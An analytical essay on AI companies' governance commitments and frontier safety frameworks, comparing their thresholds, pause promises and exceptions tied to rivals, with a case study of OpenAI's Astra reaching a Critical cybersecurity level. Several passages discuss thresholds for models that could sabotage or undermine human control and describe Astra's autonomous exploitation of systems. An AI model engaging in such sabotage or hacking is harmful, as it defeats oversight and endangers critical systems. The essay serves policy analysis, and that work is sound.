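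The inference is weak because leaderboards compare only released models, a company's strongest models may be unreleased, and the lead often changes within months. Altman's forecasts also concern OpenAI at least as much as its rivals. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, reports that by September 2026 he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right, no rival was clearly ahead. The argument also works only if at least one rival counts as value-aligned, which OpenAI has never conceded.

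The blogger was right about the timing, though, because OpenAI wrote a two-year horizon into the clause and its chief executive's forecasts now fall within it. A company that meant to keep the promise would by now have a way to estimate its rivals' chances, and could tell the public which rivals it would consider helping.

### Whether the principles of April 2026 replace the Charter

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published on 26 April 2026, set out five principles for OpenAI: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The passage closest to the old clause was under resilience, where Altman expected periods when OpenAI would need to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to make sure they had solved serious safety problems before going further. He did not say that OpenAI would stop competing with anyone.

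Desmarais (2026) compared the two texts for Euronews in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That goes further than Altman did, since he never mentions the Charter and so doesn't withdraw it. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, and Not For Private Gain found it there in September with the clause intact. OpenAI was also required to keep the Charter there under an agreement it had signed with California's attorney general six months before Altman wrote.

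The new principles haven't formally replaced the Charter, but they have largely taken over its role. In a policy agenda from June, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the guide to its work. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that, from a commercial point of view, competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. One can believe that and still think a race becomes dangerous at the end, but it is very different from the worry behind the 2018 clause.

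Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". OpenAI could start by stating whether it still considers itself bound to assist a rival. Not For Private Gain found in September that the company had given little public indication of its position on this.

### OpenAI's non-profit control

A company can also write its mission into its legal structure and give someone the power to enforce it. OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money, but the non-profit kept control. During those years the Charter was part of a contract, because the subsidiary's operating agreement, which Not For Private Gain quotes, put the mission and the Charter's principles above "any obligation to generate a profit".

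The non-profit's directors used their control in November 2023, when they dismissed Altman and said he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. The board had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but it had no way to keep the staff or the investors, and without them little of the company would have remained.

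In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its non-profit's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors have to balance profit against a stated public good, and the non-profit would become a minority shareholder that did charitable work. Critics petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities there. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused the critics of serious misconceptions and affirmed the company's commitment to its founding principles. But OpenAI gave up the plan to remove the non-profit from control, and in October 2025 the two states accepted a compromise.

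The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) set out the terms of OpenAI's recapitalization. Only the non-profit can appoint the company's directors. On safety and security issues, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

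The non-profit's control lasts only as long as it holds a special class of shares, which its board can decide to give up. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) adds that shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The non-profit will also receive extra shares if the company's value rises tenfold within 15 years, which gives the people who are supposed to slow the company down a reason not to.

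The more serious weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members, so most of the non-profit's directors are supervising themselves. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics issued a year after the deal, nine of the non-profit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026.

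*The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era* reports that Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote that the non-profit "remains in control of the for-profit". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this control was illusory, because there was no evidence of the non-profit ever imposing its values on the business. That claim was too strong even then, given the events of 2023, and there is now some further evidence against it. Kolter testified in May 2026, in a lawsuit Musk brought, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no resistance. OpenAI hasn't revealed which models these were or what worried the committee.

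Two delays show that the committee can slow a release when the company is willing to wait, but not what would happen if it tried to stop a product the company badly wanted to sell. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee's part-time members had their own staff, or that anyone had told them about the warnings that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

### Who could enforce the Charter

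The compromise also changed the Charter's legal position, though people who followed the negotiations describe the result differently. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who campaigned against OpenAI's original plan, went through the terms in *OpenAI: The nonprofit refuses to die* (2025), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The episode summary says the Charter, including its promise to assist a rival, remains binding. But the Not For Private Gain statement, which Whitmer signed, points out that the promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't.

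Both are partly right. California's attorney general can go to court over its agreement with OpenAI, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. Investors and the rival that OpenAI had promised to help have no such right over the Charter. It is also unclear what would count as a breach. The California agreement requires OpenAI to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles" it will use, and OpenAI meets the publishing requirement by keeping a web page up. Delaware's summary is a little stronger because in it the company uses those principles to carry out its mission.

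The California agreement also does not list changing the Charter's wording among the steps that need the non-profit's approval or 21 days' notice to the state. OpenAI might argue that an edited version at the same web address was still the Charter. The state would probably object, and a San Francisco court would have to decide.

California has since sued OpenAI's non-profit and company over the Hugging Face attack, on other grounds. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. If the claim succeeds, an ordinary assurance to customers could have more legal force than the Charter.

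### Anthropic's public-benefit form and its Trust

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since it began. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes its certificate of incorporation, which states that its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". This protects the directors if investors sue because safety cost them money. It doesn't oblige the directors to put safety first, whereas OpenAI's directors must do so on safety and security issues. Shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose only if they have a substantial holding.

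The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to make sure that suitable people do the balancing. According to Anthropic (2026), its small group of trustees hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. The trustees choose their own successors. They include Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Their main power is to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors, and they also help approve the company's risk reports.

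The right to choose a majority of directors is a strong power, but only when those seats are filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong user loops (2026), reports that one of the Trust's four seats was vacant in early October 2026. This left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Amodei, could break a tie. While the vacancy lasted, the Trust's directors could not outvote Amodei and the directors chosen by shareholders.

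Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expected it to become the most valuable public benefit corporation, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the sale to put more pressure on the company's structure. New investors got little power. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the company's filing created five classes of common stock and offered one for sale. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that under the proposed terms the seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single special share.

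The filing also included a check on the Trust. According to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese news site ifeng, the founders' votes let them elect three directors, and the Trust has four seats. If the trustees nominate someone for one particular seat of those four, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's staff. The trustees therefore control three of the seven seats on their own, but need the support of the committee or the employees for the fourth, which gives them a majority.

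Giving employees a say could protect the mission, since many joined because of it. But they also own shares, and the events at OpenAI in 2023 suggest that staff may not side with the people who want to slow a company down.

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, calls the Trust opaque, and its founding agreement is not public. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but didn't say how large. If that rule still applies, the founders can probably block such a change with their 50.1%. The Trust's survival would then depend a good deal on the founders, who include the managers it is meant to check.

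Lévesque compares Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (an ordinary for-profit corporation) and argues that all three end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest. In at least one apparent exception, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to give the US government unrestricted military use of its models, and the government responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. But nobody has shown that the Trust or the company's legal form influenced the refusal. There is no public case of the trustees overruling Anthropic's management, either because they haven't needed to or because they haven't been able to.

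### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

A promise that includes a number should be easier to check. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. The company said it would give this work 20% of the computing power it had already secured.

OpenAI never said how much computing capacity it had secured or how fast the team would get its share. The pledge also covered only existing capacity, and capacity in the industry grows quickly. If the company had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, the team could expect 20, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over the four years. If the whole company used 250 units the next year, the safety team's 5 units would be 2% of the total, and OpenAI could still say it was on schedule.

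Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Sutskever and Leike left that month. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year into its four-year programme, and said it would integrate the work into its other research. The *OpenAI Report Card* says the company has since dissolved three more safety teams.

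The reports are credible, since Leike complained of shortages under his own name. But outsiders can't calculate the shortfall because they had no right to see OpenAI's records, and the team's leaders had no remedy except to resign.

### Safe Superintelligence's statement

A month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In a June 2024 statement of less than a page, they said the company would have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", and that its business model would protect safety work from short-term commercial pressure. They planned to advance their models' abilities as fast as possible while making sure safety stayed ahead.

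Having nothing to sell removes the most obvious reason to rush a release. But the investors still expect a return eventually, and a company with no customers depends on them completely. The founders also didn't explain how they would measure whether safety was ahead, or what they would do if it fell behind. Outsiders can check only whether the company sells anything before it has built superintelligence. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the plan to sell nothing until then might change, and that he saw value in letting the public experience powerful AI gradually. Gradual release may well be safer, and he didn't need anyone's permission to consider it.

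### The promises compared

| Promise | Is the condition observable? | Is the action specific? | Who judges? | What happens on breach? | Who can change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board (2014) | Partly: the sale was public, but the creation of AGI might not be | Partly: a board with secret terms | The board, whose members Google never named | Unknown; perhaps a private lawsuit | Google and DeepMind, in private |
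| OpenAI's openness (2015) | No condition given | No | OpenAI | Nothing | OpenAI |
| Charter: do safety research (2018) | No condition given | No | OpenAI | The two states might object, since 2025 | OpenAI, perhaps subject to the states |
| Charter: publish less for safety reasons (2018) | No | No | OpenAI | As above | As above |
| Charter: assist a rival (2018) | No: it depends on a forecast | Partly: "stop competing" is clearer than "assist" | Nobody named | As above | As above |
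| OpenAI's 20% of computing power (2023) | Yes: it applied at once | Partly: a number, but no public total or timetable | OpenAI | Nothing | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's public-benefit purpose | No condition given | No | The directors | A lawsuit by large shareholders | The board and shareholders |
| The Trust elects four directors | Yes: a seat is empty | Yes | The trustees, with a check on one seat | Probably a lawsuit | The trustees with the company, or a large majority of shareholders |
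| Safe Superintelligence puts safety ahead (2024) | No | Partly: no earlier product | The company | Nothing | The company |
| OpenAI decides safety issues by its mission alone (2025) | Partly: OpenAI hasn't published what counts as a safety issue | Partly | The directors and the safety committee | The states can sue | OpenAI, with the states' consent |
| OpenAI explains changes to its principles (2026) | Yes, if the change is public | Partly | OpenAI | Nothing | OpenAI |

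The two firmest promises in the table are the Trust's right to elect directors and OpenAI's duty to decide safety issues by its mission. They cover who makes decisions and on what grounds, but not what those decisions should be. OpenAI accepted its duty when it needed two states not to oppose its restructuring, which suggests that governments get the most binding promises when a company wants something from them. None of the promises in the table specifies what staff should do when a test shows that a model is dangerous. Companies have left that to their safety frameworks.

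## What companies say they will do when a model proves dangerous

AI companies promise in their safety frameworks to take particular actions if a model turns out to have a particular dangerous ability. In most of these promises, the company names a capability threshold, tests whether a model has reached it, and lists the safeguards such a model needs. It also says what it will do if the safeguards aren't ready, such as delay the release. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, called these if-then commitments. Companies broadly agree on which abilities to worry about, but they differ on what to do when safeguards aren't ready, especially on whether a company has to stop while its rivals continue.

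### From a threshold to a safeguard

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could get from the tools of 2021. Because OpenAI can't ask novices to make a pathogen, it tests the model on skills it thinks novices lack and need, mainly the ability to work out why a laboratory procedure has failed, and compares the model with human experts.

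OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the results for Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse many dangerous questions, so a low score could reflect refusals as well as a lack of knowledge. The company therefore also calculates an upper bound by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Level that suggests High ability | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
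|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Finding errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge that textbooks lack | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed the warning level on three of the four tests, though it passed one only because refusals counted as correct. OpenAI treats the model as High as a precaution, but says laboratory studies might change this conclusion. The framework calls for protecting a High model against theft and, before release, against misuse. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

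The company makes a judgement at each step of this process, even though it looks mechanical. The threshold concerns what a novice could do in a laboratory, but the tests measure answers to written questions. OpenAI chose the questions and the warning levels, and it is considering retiring two of the tests because models may now score too well for the results to be informative. It is also hard to say when a safeguard is good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, found it very unclear what level of assurance would be enough for the safeguards against misuse.

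### Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens, and required different protections at each level. Anthropic promised to pause the training of stronger models whenever it could build them but could not yet put the required protections in place. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) summed up the 2023 policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

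Version 2 of Anthropic's policy, from October 2024, kept the promise but gave the company more room in applying it. Anthropic now required its staff to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, rather than relying on tests it had fixed in advance. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. A model that could copy itself and survive without human help would have automatically needed stronger safeguards under the first version, but only prompted more tests under the second. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that speed up AI research.

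Anthropic made these changes after a year of experience. It reported at the time that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. Rushed tests can miss a dangerous ability, so the longer interval between tests was defensible, though it also let a model go untested for longer.

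In a footnote to version 2, Anthropic also said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, because Anthropic's model would then add little to the danger. It promised to acknowledge the overall risk in that case and to press the US government to regulate. The promise to pause therefore depended partly on other companies well before the 2026 rewrite.

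Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Eight days later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic said that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting hold of an unrestricted model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but a company that writes its own requirements can meet them partly by narrowing them. Outsiders can't easily tell whether Anthropic changed the standard because of this argument or to meet a deadline.

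### Company plans and industry-wide recommendations

Anthropic completely rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped the general promise not to go ahead without adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one company paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

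The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations alone. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and appears to be the latest, sets out both for four thresholds:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model significantly helps people with a basic technical education to make and use such weapons. Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections or improve on them, and expects this to satisfy its own recommendation to the industry.
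- **New chemical and biological weapons.** The model can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic plans to extend its ASL-3 protections to more uses. It recommends that the industry make jailbreaks and theft unlikely to succeed even for well-resourced attackers.
- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely heavily on the model, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic plans to publish what it knows about the model's behaviour and the company's monitoring. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that no such sabotage will occur.
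- **Automated research.** The model can replace top research teams or dramatically speed up their work. Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security research, keep records of all critical AI development and test its models' alignment. It recommends security that could probably withstand leading states.

Anthropic's plans fall further short of its own recommendations as the danger increases. It expects to do everything it recommends about known weapons, but for automated research it promises to work on security without promising to reach the recommended level. It planned, for example, to start several unconventional security projects, and reported in April 2026 that it had, but it could keep that promise even if the projects failed.

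The thresholds have changed too. Anthropic's February threshold for new weapons covered any model that significantly helped a team make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. The May version requires a model that could replace a leading specialist, but the weapon need only be about as destructive as COVID-19. It isn't obvious whether this makes the threshold easier to reach. Anthropic says the new wording better fits the danger it is worried about.

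Anthropic's firmest remaining duties are about disclosure. It must publish a risk report every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days if it finds that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed publicly. It must say when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models (its marginal risk). If Anthropic relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and explain what it has done to bring about regulation. The company's board and Trust must approve such a report. Outsiders can easily check whether a report came out on time, but they could never easily check whether a risk was "acceptable". Disclosure alone doesn't prevent a company from going ahead with a model that it has honestly reported to be very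 dangerous.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

An appendix to Anthropic's policy contains what remains of the promise to stop. Two commitments in the appendix apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or will have one imminently, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
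| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and to delay until it does |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything |

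Anthropic's two promises to delay don't apply if even one careless competitor has a comparable model. They also don't apply if Anthropic lacks clear or strong evidence about its rivals, which may be hard to get because their best models may be secret. The 2023 policy required a company to stop if it was unsure about its safeguards, but a company that is unsure about its rivals may now continue. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not specify when.

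Conditional promises can still be useful. If several leading companies each promised to be as careful as the others, none would have to fear falling behind by keeping its promise. But each would need evidence that the others were keeping theirs, which is why Anthropic expects developers to demonstrate their precautions. Independent assessors with access to several companies could provide that evidence, so stronger outside testing may strengthen the commitments.

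### When AI starts to speed up AI research

Anthropic treats the automated-research threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because AI is doing much of the research.

"Dramatic" means that progress runs at twice its normal rate. Anthropic illustrates this with a year in which developers use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of computing three times as productive. Together these have the effect of a ninefold increase in computing power:

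3 × 3 = 9

Twice the rate means achieving two such years of progress in one. Because growth compounds, the result is 81-fold growth, not 18-fold:

9 × 9 = 81

That is a high bar, especially if most of the gain has to come from research. AI researchers can invent better methods, but they can't quickly build data centres. If computing power still only tripled, methods would have to become 27 times as productive in a year, since 3 × 27 = 81. That is three years' worth of improvement at the normal threefold annual rate in this example. Anthropic notes that doubling its researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

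Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and that progress will speed up further if the trend continues. Otherwise a company could cross the threshold just by hiring more people or buying more chips.

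In July Anthropic decided how its threshold applies when AI only keeps progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold growth a year without AI, but AI keeps it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate (3 × 3 = 9), but the company is still moving at its old pace, so it has not crossed the threshold by this route. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway improvement, which steady progress gives less reason to expect. Under this rule, a company could come to depend on AI for half its progress without crossing this part of the threshold. Anthropic would then have to rely on its other test, whether the models could replace the staff, or on the separate threshold for sabotage.

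In February the threshold was a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Anthropic clarified the wording in April and changed it again in July, conceding that the threshold had been hard to define in practice. Some revision is reasonable because nobody has seen such a model before, but it also lets the company change the threshold as its models approach it. Anthropic's published list of changes at least lets outsiders notice when that happens.

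### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI still has a general promise to stop. It tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It limits its framework to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California law sets a far lower threshold for catastrophic risk.

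Each kind of ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High model would make existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before releasing one. A Critical model would create a new kind of danger, and OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it plans no release. For all three kinds of ability, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

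OpenAI rates a model High in self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would infer this from a superhuman research agent, or from progress at five times the 2024 rate over several months, so that an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 would take about four weeks. On Anthropic's illustrative numbers, a fivefold rate lasting a whole year would mean about 59,000-fold growth (9⁵). The companies measure progress differently, so the comparison is rough, but an acceleration could cross Anthropic's threshold long before OpenAI's.

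OpenAI may also loosen its safeguards because of a rival. It must first rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements if three conditions hold:

1. It judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It says publicly that it is making the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

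These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's appendix because OpenAI must show that a careless rival exists before it may relax anything. The first condition is looser, since a company could argue that almost any single release adds little once a similar model is available.

Fortune (2025) described the clause as a willingness to release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had earlier said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk. The 2025 revision also removed persuasion from the list of tracked abilities. The subject returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which includes risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI published this second document in May 2026 to show how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the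 foundation for managing the most serious risks.

### Google DeepMind and three shorter frameworks

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control. Google DeepMind (2025) said in September that it had sharpened the levels' definitions to identify the most serious threats, and that it continues to apply safeguards before a model reaches a threshold. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in some domains.

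In its first framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind said it would pause release or development, or take other steps such as more precise tests, if a model reached a warning level too early. The September 2025 version relies mainly on a review. Before an external release, staff must present a safety case for each threshold the model has reached. The company extended these reviews to large-scale internal use for some abilities, including advanced AI research. It recommends levels of protection against theft for the whole industry, and its own adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar measures. Anthropic took much the same position on this in 2026.

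In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic cyberattack or a catastrophe with chemical or biological weapons, and Meta could not reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", the promise no longer applies once another company offers a model with the same ability.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework in August 2025 with unusually precise numbers. A model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons, and should lie in less than half of the cases on a test of honesty. Anyone with the test can check such a rule. But precision doesn't make a threshold demanding, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass.

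The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. The laboratory is a Chinese state-backed institute that trains its own models, so it isn't under quite the same commercial pressure as the others. The framework uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risk. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its development, its release or both.

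| Framework | Trigger | Required action | Promise to stop | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Help with chemical or biological weapons; possible sabotage; automated research | Follow the company plan and publish risk reports | Only for automated research, when Anthropic clearly leads or all relevant rivals are careful | May continue if a rival is careless or the evidence is unclear |
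| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: also during development | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | May lower safeguards after confirming that a rival lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025, extended in April 2026) | A Critical Capability Level | Review before release and some large-scale internal use; recommended security | Release depends on the review; no firm promise to stop training | Security measures may depend on what other developers do |
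| Meta (February 2025) | The model would uniquely enable a catastrophe | High: no release. Critical: very limited access | At Critical, if Meta can't reduce the risk | Abilities already available elsewhere are not "unique" |
| xAI (August 2025) | Too many answers about weapons, or too many lies, on set tests | Improve safeguards before deployment | May shut down a system in an emergency | No explicit clause about rivals |
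| Shanghai AI Laboratory (July 2025) | A yellow or red line | Yellow: stronger safeguards and controlled release | At red, suspend development, release or both | No explicit clause about rivals |

### A model that can replace the research staff

Suppose a company finds that one of its models could do all the work of its research staff at a similar cost. The company's security would stop ordinary criminals from stealing the model but probably not a determined state. The company suspects that a rival is close to having a similar model, but has no proof.

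Anthropic would have crossed its automated-research threshold and would fall short of the security it recommends to the industry. It could still continue, because neither of its promises to delay would apply without clear evidence that it had a lead or strong evidence that every relevant rival was well protected. It would have to publish its analysis of the risk and explain why the benefits justified continuing. If Anthropic instead had clear evidence that nobody else was close, it would have to stop until it could argue strongly that the risk was contained. It could also restart once it no longer believed its lead was significant, even if its security had not improved.

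OpenAI's obligations depend largely on whether the model counts as Critical. The model fits OpenAI's description of that threshold because it could fully automate AI research, but the specific indicators are a superhuman agent or a fivefold acceleration. OpenAI could argue that a model only as good as its staff is High, in which case the framework would require High-standard security controls but not a halt. If the model is Critical, OpenAI must stop developing it further until the company has specified adequate protection. Suspicion about a rival would not excuse OpenAI from stopping, because the framework's clause on rivals requires rigorous confirmation. OpenAI could also change the framework, and its 2025 text says it expects to do so before any model becomes Critical.

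Google DeepMind's framework has a capability level for a model that can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. At that level, the company recommends security against well-equipped state attackers. It would have to approve a safety case before using the model on a large scale, even internally, so the review could keep the model out of the research teams. But the company could continue training, because it has not firmly promised to stop and the security level is only a recommendation.

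None of the three promises to stop would protect a model the company already has, because a thief can copy a finished model just as easily while training is paused. In version 2 of its policy, Anthropic promised to delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if it could find no adequate way to protect them, even temporarily. Keeping that promise would have cost much more than a pause, and the company's current plan has nothing like it.

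### Astra and the "critical" threshold

A real case tested OpenAI's promise to halt in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached that level, and it released the model two days later.

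A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks for them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and supervised it without giving it ideas. Astra succeeded after 29 hours against a version that turned out to lack some protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also took over a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

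The outside evidence was more mixed. Irregular, a company that tests AI for hacking ability, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used the lack of a successful attack, and the word "many" in its own definition, to argue that Astra was still only High. To its credit, it chose the stricter label.

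OpenAI's response fell short of the full halt that a plain reading of the framework suggests. On 7 August it paused only the internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. It had also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, but it attributes that pause to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold and that many Astra tasks remained paused. Other Astra training and testing continued under the new rules. On 28 August OpenAI restarted a large run for future versions of Astra, four days before it publicly called the current version Critical.

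Whether this broke the promise depends on what "specified" means. OpenAI has to halt only until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. By 18 August it had defined stronger security requirements and started to introduce them. If those requirements were the Critical standard, the duty to halt may have ended before all the protections were in place. But if OpenAI has to publish the standard in the framework, the duty still applied when it restarted the run. The first reading seems closer to the wording, though it makes the promise much weaker than "halt further development" sounds. OpenAI hasn't said exactly when it settled on a Critical standard.

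The framework separately requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of a Critical model during development. OpenAI's safeguards were substantial, and a company that only wanted to appear careful could have done less. OpenAI encrypted saved versions of Astra, isolated its test environments and monitored every use of the model with software tools. It estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

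OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework before a model became Critical, but it did not. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards stage by stage in November, but the April 2025 text still appears to be the latest version of the framework. OpenAI therefore released its first Critical model under rules it already considered out of date.

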